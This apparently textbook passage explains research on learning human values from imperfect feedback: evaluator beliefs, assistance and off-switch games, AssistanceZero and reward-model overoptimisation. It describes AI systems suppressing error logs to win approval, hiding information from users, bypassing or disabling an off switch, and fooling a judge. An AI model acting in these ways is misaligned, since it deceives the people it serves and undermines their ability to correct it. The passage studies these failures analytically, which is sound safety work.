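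Lang and colleagues also assume that the record depends only on what happened and that the system doesn't write it. An assistant that writes its own monthly report for the family has more ways to create a false impression than their model covers.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If engineers know what the evaluator believed the AI did, they can treat each rating as a rating of that behaviour. The parent's approval of the new insurance then counts as approval of cheap insurance with flood cover.

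Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings of their two examples, giving the learning procedure the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback in that setting was also compatible with worse policies.

The remaining failure has the same cause. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 21 for success with suppression and 1 for success without it would produce the same choices as the true values, which are 11 for both. A system that learned the wrong values would suppress errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

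Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. A change to the value function goes undetected if, for every possible record, it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief. They prove that these are the only changes that unlimited comparisons cannot detect, apart from adding a constant. In the long-log example no such change exists, so the feedback determines the value function. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred values. For when there is ambiguity, they construct a case in which, even with the correction, some value functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

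Knowing the evaluator's beliefs may be unnecessary if the evaluator can learn more about what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full inspections with many partial ones, which take fewer resources, or letting the evaluator question the system. The second option depends on truthful answers, and getting them is still an unsolved problem.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every sequence of events that could lie behind a bank statement. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of an outcome that a person cares about, such as money saved or cover lost. The person gives each feature f a weight w_f, and the true value of a behaviour is

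G(s) = Σ λ_f(s) · w_f,

where λ_f(s) is how strongly the feature is actually present. The person's rating uses the same weights but depends on how strongly the feature seems to be present in the observation o, written ε_f(o):

rating(o) = Σ ε_f(o) · w_f.

A *human belief model* consists of the list of features, the functions λ and ε, and anything known in advance about the weights. A system can use this model to find weights that explain the ratings, then apply those weights to what really happened.

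Suppose the parent cares about two features of an insurance offer: savings, in hundreds of euros, and loss of flood cover. The first offer saves €300 and drops the cover, but the parent notices only the saving and rates it 3, so the weight on savings must be 1. The weight on lost cover could still be anything, including a large positive number. The second offer saves €400 and also drops the cover, but says so on its front page. The parent rates it −1, so the weight on lost cover must be −5. The system can now calculate that the first offer was worth 3 − 5 = −2, although the parent rated it 3.

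Lang and Forré make the same point with computer code. If an evaluator never notices a security flaw, a value function that rewards security flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one program in which the evaluator does spot a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the earlier mistake remains in the data.

Lang and Forré's general result gives the condition under which this works. Each rated observation gives a list of the feature strengths the evaluator believes are present. If adding and subtracting multiples of these lists can produce the actual feature strengths of every possible behaviour, the ratings determine the true value of everything the system could do. They call such a belief model *complete*. The evaluator can misjudge some cases but must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that matters. If the parent has never noticed any clause in any policy, modelling cannot recover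 what the clauses are worth to the family.

Prior knowledge about the weights can supply some of the missing information. Lang and Forré work through a small version of the robot-hand problem, in which a hand must press a button on a two-by-two grid and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. Knowing that only presses can earn reward is not enough to determine the value function. The ambiguity disappears with the added assumption that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

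### Covering an unknown belief model

Engineers don't have a list of the features a person cares about, so they can't write down the true belief model. Lang and Forré show that they can use a substitute if it *covers* the true one, meaning that for any weights the person might have, some weights in the substitute give every behaviour the same true value and every observation the same rating.

For example, the parent may think of leisure spending as a single feature, while the assistant tracks the music lessons, the gym and the film subscription separately. The assistant can reproduce any weight the parent gives to leisure by giving all three items that weight, provided that its account of what the parent believes about the items adds up to what the parent believes about leisure. The assistant's more detailed model then covers the parent's. However, the assistant has to learn three weights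 instead of one, so it needs more varied ratings. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If the covering model has no ambiguity, it leads to the correct values even if nobody knows the true model.

They propose looking for a covering model inside a *foundation model*, a large network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The network turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, its *representation*. Other researchers have found that weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to concepts people recognise. If that holds for the features an evaluator cares about, the representation could be used in place of those features. The procedure would have three steps.

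1. Feed the network what the evaluator saw, and record its representation.
2. Train a *linear probe*, which is one weight for each internal number, to reproduce the evaluator's ratings from that representation.
3. Feed the network the full behaviour, and use the same weights to calculate its value.

The first step has to capture what the evaluator believed, including any mistakes, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. It is simplest when the record lacks facts that even a more capable evaluator could not recover. In that case, the same network can process both the record and the full behaviour, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what the evaluator saw when learning from ratings.

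The problem is harder when the evaluator has the information but doesn't understand it, as when they read a long program and miss a flaw. A capable network might recognise the flaw and represent the evaluator as knowing about it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a network writes without changing its internal representation.

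Lang and Forré proved the results on completeness and covering but ran no experiments. The proofs assume exact ratings. If the evaluator only picks the better of two records, the probe can learn the ratings only up to a constant, and the guarantee of correct values then fails for most networks. It is not known how much this would matter in practice.

### When annotators know too little

A simpler approach estimates only how far to trust each judgement, without modelling what the evaluator believes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), a workshop paper, observes that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to factual accuracy. It attributes much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to check facts. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback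 probably matches their actual values.

Using a separate β for each feature could help, because a single β undervalues features that people have trouble judging. This is why the assistant chose the vegetables over the better tariff. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, but the more accurate one only 60% of the time because they can rarely tell which it is. With a β of 1 for both, length is worth about 1 and accuracy about 0.4. Using a β of 0.2 for accuracy raises its worth to about 2.

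In a test designed to produce unreliable feedback, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The size of the correction depends on the estimated reliability, β. In this example, a β of 0.4 would give accuracy and length about equal weight. If a bias leads annotators to pick a confident false answer over a hesitant true one 60% of the time, a lower β makes the false answer look even more valuable.

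### When the system is the one with missing information

Lang and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what happened. In a conversation, the system may lack important facts too, such as what the user is trying to achieve. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate a hidden state from observations before it can interpret people's comparisons.

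The learner keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities after every observation. To do so, it uses a learned model of how the state changes and what each state looks like from outside. That model is slightly wrong, so each update can add error. If c is the limit on the error from a single update, Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error after t updates is at most

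c · (1 − α^t) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ),

provided that α is below 1. The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the futures of any two hidden states. It is 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state, and 1 if the current state has no influence on the next. κ_Φ measures in the same way how much the observations from different states overlap.

If κ_Φ is 0.5 and κ_P is 0.8, then α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c, however long the interaction lasts. If κ_P falls to 0.6, α reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer applies.

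Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the learner's final estimate of the reward function by a sum of three parts. The first shrinks as people provide more comparisons. The second comes from the learner's inaccurate model of the hidden state, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The third comes from a term that keeps the estimate stable when the data are uninformative. So a developer can't fix a system that misunderstands its users' situation just by collecting more comparisons.

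The condition on α requires the influence of the hidden state's past to fade quickly, which rules out many facts that matter to people. If nobody acts, a house with flood cover keeps it and a house without cover stays uncovered. The two starting states never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1 regardless of the observations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still estimate such a state well. However, the theorem doesn't rule out an early mistake about flood cover that distorts how the learner interprets every later rating.

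## Assistants that know they are uncertain

An assistant that keeps track of how uncertain it is can seek feedback instead of waiting for it. It can ask a question, or propose a plan and hold off until someone answers. An *assistance game* models this with two players, a person and an AI, who share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

### One goal, two players

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the standard definition. At each step the person and the assistant both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_A are the two actions, and θ describes the goal. The person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and can base its actions on everything it has seen so far, including what the person does. The two players do as well as possible when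 they maximise

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ)],

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over time steps. Two earlier papers introduced the idea under other names. One, from 2014, called it a hidden-goal decision process, and the other, from 2016, called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

An assistance game treats learning and acting as one problem, so the assistant asks a question whenever the answer is worth more than the time it takes. RLHF instead fits a value model first and optimises it afterwards. The assistant's reward in an assistance game also depends on θ, not on whether the person approves, so it would gain nothing from the parent's mistaken approval of the cheaper insurance.

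Uncertainty about its goals changes what an assistant does only if it can learn more about them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that a system that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possibilities. For example, an assistant that is 60% sure a family would be glad to cancel its gym membership, and can't ask, will cancel it just as an assistant with no doubts would.

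*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach. The AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The paper works within these principles without endorsing them.

### The off-switch game

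A system with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their game, the assistant can switch itself off, propose its plan and let the person decide, or carry out the plan without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which.

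| The assistant's choice | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person stops the plan only when it is bad. If U is the plan's value, the general inequality is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and the right side is the value of the assistant's better alternative. Deferring gains the smaller of two amounts: the expected harm it prevents, here 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the expected benefit it keeps, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain is therefore 4, which is the left side, 6, minus the right side, 2. It is zero only if the assistant already knows that the plan won't do harm, or that it won't do good. This matches a theorem in decision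 theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, since the person's decision in this game is free information about U.

### People who make mistakes

If the person decides wrongly with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 · 10 · (1 − e) − 0.4 · 10 · e = 6 − 10e.

This beats acting without asking only while e is below 0.4. The assistant's best guess, that the plan is good, is wrong 40% of the time, so deferring helps only if the person errs less often than that. An assistant that is 90% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. If it is certain, even a small chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about certainty and also considers a penalty for deferring.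 If asking takes up time worth 1 in the example above, the limit on e falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann choice model, and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that this person allows a plan of value U instead of switching the assistant off, which is worth 0. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring gains

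Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

over the better alternative. The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's value, and a correction is a decision against the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning strikes. With μ = 1 and β = 1, an assistant with σ = 2 gains about 0.2 by deferring, but one with σ = 0.5 loses about 0.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normal beliefs and Boltzmann errors, and shows that the assistant's choice then depends on only five statistics.

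The assistant bases this choice on its own estimate of its uncertainty, which may be wrong. Suppose it believes the plan is good with probability 0.95, the true probability is 0.6, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The assistant calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. Under the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't just make an assistant doubt everything. They also note that the person is the assistant's only source of information in their model. If the assistant could learn the plan's value another way, it might disable its off switch, find out, and then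 decide for itself.

### When neither side knows everything

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the assumptions that the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. It also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that each player knows how the other behaves.

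In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| What the person knows | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

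If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected value of always asking, over all four combinations, is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code never does much harm, and when the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern. The person then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement. The assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though both have the same goal and the person makes no mistakes.

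They also prove when full deference is optimal. If the assistant observes nothing about the situation that the person doesn't already know, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. The original off-switch game meets this condition. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal policy in which it never defers. Full deference is also optimal if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. In the file example, if the assistant could tell the person which type of code it has, the person would run the code only in the two good combinations, which raises the value to 2.

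### Why a little communication can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues argue that giving the assistant a limited way to communicate can make it defer less, even though this might seem like a step towards full deference. Suppose an assistant has found one of three energy contracts, and only the parent knows which of four circumstances the family will be in next year. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

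| Family's circumstances | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the assistant can only ask "Shall I sign?", it does best by always asking. The parent agrees only in circumstance 4, and the average value is 60 / 12 = 5. Signing contract C without asking would lower the average to 4.9.

Now the assistant can add one tick to its question. The best use of the tick is to distinguish contract A from contract B, because signing the wrong one of the two does the most harm. The assistant then signs contract C without asking, and the average rises to 79 / 12, or about 6.6. If it asked about all three contracts, C would have to share a signal with A or B, and the average would be 6.5. With a separate signal for each contract, it can go back to asking every time, for an average of 6.9.

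This table changes one figure from the published example, raising the value of contract C in circumstance 3 from 2 to 3 on this scale. With the original figure, always asking does only as well as signing contract C without asking. The change breaks that tie, so the claim still holds.

Better information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant asks about every piece of code, and the average value is 1. If the person sees the full number instead, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less after it loses information, or after the person loses ways to communicate with it.

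More information or communication never lowers the expected value in these games, provided both players act optimally. The assistant sometimes bypasses the person, and Garber and colleagues argue that this can be harmful even when it maximises the shared payoff, because that payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

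### Assistants that hide information

An assistant can also affect what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever hide information. The paper calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action has the same effects on the world and the same reward but gives the person strictly more information.

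In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant that shares the person's goal reveals its failures, whereas RLHF with an evaluator who sees only the log can teach a system to hide them. The assistant tries to install a program on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, there is always an optimal solution in which it takes no interfering actions.

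An assistant with private information may hide things to communicate. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the software. If it can't send messages, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The incentive disappears if it can tell the person everything it knows. Removing versions also counts as hiding information only when the action is judged in isolation, because a person who knows the assistant's habit learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant's whole policy is judged by what such a person learns, some optimal solution never involves hiding information.

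An assistant may also hide or falsify information to find out what a person wants. For example, a person might care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics work and only a little about the brand of its processor. If both computers on offer today are ordinary, an honest choice between them reveals only the preferred brand. The assistant could make one look like a graphics computer and see which the person picks, so that it can choose better for them later. The person could prevent this by using today's choice as a code for their preference about graphics, but few people would think of that. A more natural solution is to let the person state their preferences directly. If both sides can send messages freely, one optimal solution is for the assistant not to interfere and for the person to take observations at face value and choose what they like best.

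The remaining incentive comes from human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, the person expects an advantage of 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they choose correctly 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the advantage is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.86.

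Extra communication doesn't remove this incentive, because neither side has private information to share. The incentive disappears if the person always chooses correctly, since both documents are then worth 4. It can also disappear if the person is less reliable. At β = 0.5, for example, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. An assistant would therefore need an accurate estimate of how people err to justify withholding the manual.

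Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The assistant knew some facts about them, the person knew others, and the assistant could hide products from view. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average result. With more private information, it did better by hiding more, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, effectively making the choice for the person.

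As with evaluators in RLHF, a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for what the assistant hides. Users who don't know the policy could find it hard to tell the same behaviour from deception.

### Is deference guaranteed?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI that is uncertain about human preferences might still refuse to defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

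The off-switch argument depends on the assistant treating the person's decision as useful information. An assistant might instead be certain that its plan is worth 2 and treat a refusal as chance rather than evidence about the plan. If it expects the person to agree 60% of the time, it values deferring at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting. Neth's other reason applies when the answer doesn't reveal the person's preferences. For example, a parent who approves whatever shows the smallest total will approve the policy without flood cover, whether or not they want that cover.

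Uncertainty alone does not guarantee that an assistant will defer to people. Deferring makes sense when the assistant updates on people's answers and is more likely to be wrong than they are. Designers can work towards both conditions by choosing how the system makes decisions and by giving people better information. Choosing how the system makes decisions is easier when it plans explicitly than when it is a trained network whose decision rule nobody wrote down.

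This reply still relies on the assistant to judge its own reliability. A designer could add a rule requiring it to always ask before certain actions. Suppose the assistant believes its plan is good with probability 0.95, and the person errs 10% of the time. If the assistant is right about the probability, the rule lowers expected value by 0.5 per decision. If the true probability is 0.6, the rule raises expected value by 3. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance of such overconfidence is above 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14%. The threshold would be lower for actions that could do much more harm than a bad contract.

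### A building assistant in Minecraft

The examples above have a handful of possible situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games on a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players receive +1 for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

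The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With a simulated person, the assistant built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to avoid placing blocks. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

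The AssistanceZero method separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AssistanceZero works in four steps.

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations.
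3. The assistant takes an action that did well in the simulations.
4. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the true goals, the person's actual moves, the rewards and the results of the search.

With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

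### Which model of the person works

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating a person. Two of the models assumed that people act almost optimally, one of them roughly according to the Boltzmann model. These two predicted real players' actions least accurately and finished over 95% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that simply imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated.

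The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. It finished 44% of a house in five minutes and 75% in ten, while real people finished 42% and 80%. The model was based on recordings of only five players over 18 building sessions.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembled the early stages of training a language model. One predicted the person's next actions from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted when it was confident. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the chosen model of a person.

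| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the expert-imitating assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke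 one or two of them, it removed the rest.

The study shows that an assistant can help real people while inferring a complicated goal from behaviour. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the two. RLHF would have required people to compare single actions, and more than half of the assistant's actions are movements that are hard to judge on their own.

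Minecraft also avoids several difficulties of learning human values. The person sees the whole plan and every block, so partial observability affects only the assistant. During training, the researchers could score each action against the true goal. They drew the goals from a collection of houses that people had built, and kept separate houses for testing. Nobody has a comparable collection of complete descriptions of what families want.

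Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models. Written task descriptions would serve as hidden goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. However, its reward would depend on the judge's verdict, a proxy for success, so it could still gain by fooling the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, giving the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user never notices, as long as the tests catch them.

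## Reward models for language models: measured gains and losses

Developers usually train language models with RLHF, not as players in an assistance game. Experiments since 2022 show that an imperfect reward model can still greatly improve a system, but too much optimisation against the reward model can undo the improvement.

### InstructGPT against untuned models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers turned GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each request, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF. They tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose data had not been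 used in training.

| Alternative to the largest InstructGPT | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without tuning | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate example answers | 73% |

The last row comes closest to isolating the reward model's contribution, because both systems had learned from the example answers. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text.

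The reward model behind these gains correctly predicted which of two answers a contractor would prefer only 72% of the time, and 70% of the time for contractors whose judgements were not in its training data.

The preference rates measure only the approval of judges who had not written the requests and could misread what users wanted. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The tuning lowered GPT-3's results on some public tests, such as reading comprehension, but mixing some of the original training into the tuning removed much of that loss.

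### Selecting with a noisy score

A simple calculation shows how an inaccurate score can produce a large gain. In *best-of-n selection*, a system drafts n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the true value of the drafts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the true value, and the score ranks two random drafts correctly only two-thirds of the time.

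The highest score among 100 drafts is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean score. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.5, that draft's true value is on average half as many standard deviations above the mean true value, a gain of 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25. Choosing from ten drafts would gain 0.77, and choosing from a thousand would gain 1.62. These gains are relative to a single random draft from the untuned system, whose true value averages 0. In about 8% of cases, the best-scoring of 100 drafts is still worse than that average.

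Selection helps, but the score overstates the gain. In units of true value, the winning draft scores about 5 but is worth 1.25, so three quarters of its score is error. Gao and colleagues treat this overstatement as one form of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If this were the only form, more selection would always help, though by less and less.

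An error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the effect of errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. The paper cites an analysis in which true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on this relation.

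### When a few errors are enormous

The gain from selection can vanish if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what such errors do to a system that optimises a reward model.

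Suppose the error is independent of true value and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The table compares this case with the normal errors above. In each row, the system returns a draft chosen at random from the top-scoring fraction.

| Drafts the system chooses from | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.7 |
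| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a draft needs a score of about 100 to reach the top 0.01%. True value almost never exceeds 4, so nearly all of that score is error. The errors are independent of true value, so drafts with huge errors are on average no better than random ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the limit the selected answers are worth exactly as much as the untuned system's, a result they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

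RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting system, but Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not prevent this. The divergence is the average, over the tuned system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely tuning has made each answer. Suppose, as in the example, that an untuned system produces an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a million attempts, and tuning raises this to once in 1,000. The expected score rises by about 2, and the divergence is only 0.006. If tuning instead raises the frequency of errors above a million from once in a trillion attempts to once in 100,000, the expected score rises by about 20, and the divergence is only 0.00015. The system can therefore get ever higher scores with ever smaller divergence, while true value barely changes.

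Existing reward models don't seem to have errors this extreme. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts from a language model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A system that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in score at a divergence of about 13. The tests covered two fairly small reward models and only part of the possible inputs, so they don't rule out heavy tails in other models.

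Bounding the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. If its reward stopped changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it could receive the same reward for a bad day as for losing everything, so it would have no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

### How gains turn into losses

Independent errors can waste optimisation, but they can't make the selected answers worse than random ones, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. They used the same setting as InstructGPT, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* scorer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies with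 between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

In nearly all of these experiments the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then the gold score under best-of-n selection, measured from the untuned system's average, follows

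R(d) = d(α − βd).

α describes how quickly optimisation increases the gain at the start, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and therefore four times its KL divergence. Beyond that point, the system is worse than it was before tuning.

The next table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both rows.

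| β | Drafts at the peak | Gain at the peak | Drafts at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 150 | 1.0 | about 24 million |
| 0.5 | about 6 | 0.5 | about 150 |

With β = 0.25, a developer would hardly ever generate enough drafts to do worse than the untuned system. With β = 0.5, generating 150 drafts, the best number for the better proxy, brings no gain.

For reinforcement learning, a different curve fits:

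R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting system, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

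### Why true value falls

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation pushes the system beyond the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. Suppose no answer in the training data is longer than four paragraphs, and each paragraph adds 1 to an answer's true value. The proxy learns to add 1 per paragraph. If every paragraph after the fourth actually subtracts 1, an eight-paragraph answer scores 8 but has a true value of 0, and a ninth paragraph makes it worse than no answer.

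In this example, the error depends on the answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. The reward models they tested appear to be light-tailed, so the decline probably comes from dependence between error and true value, as in this example.

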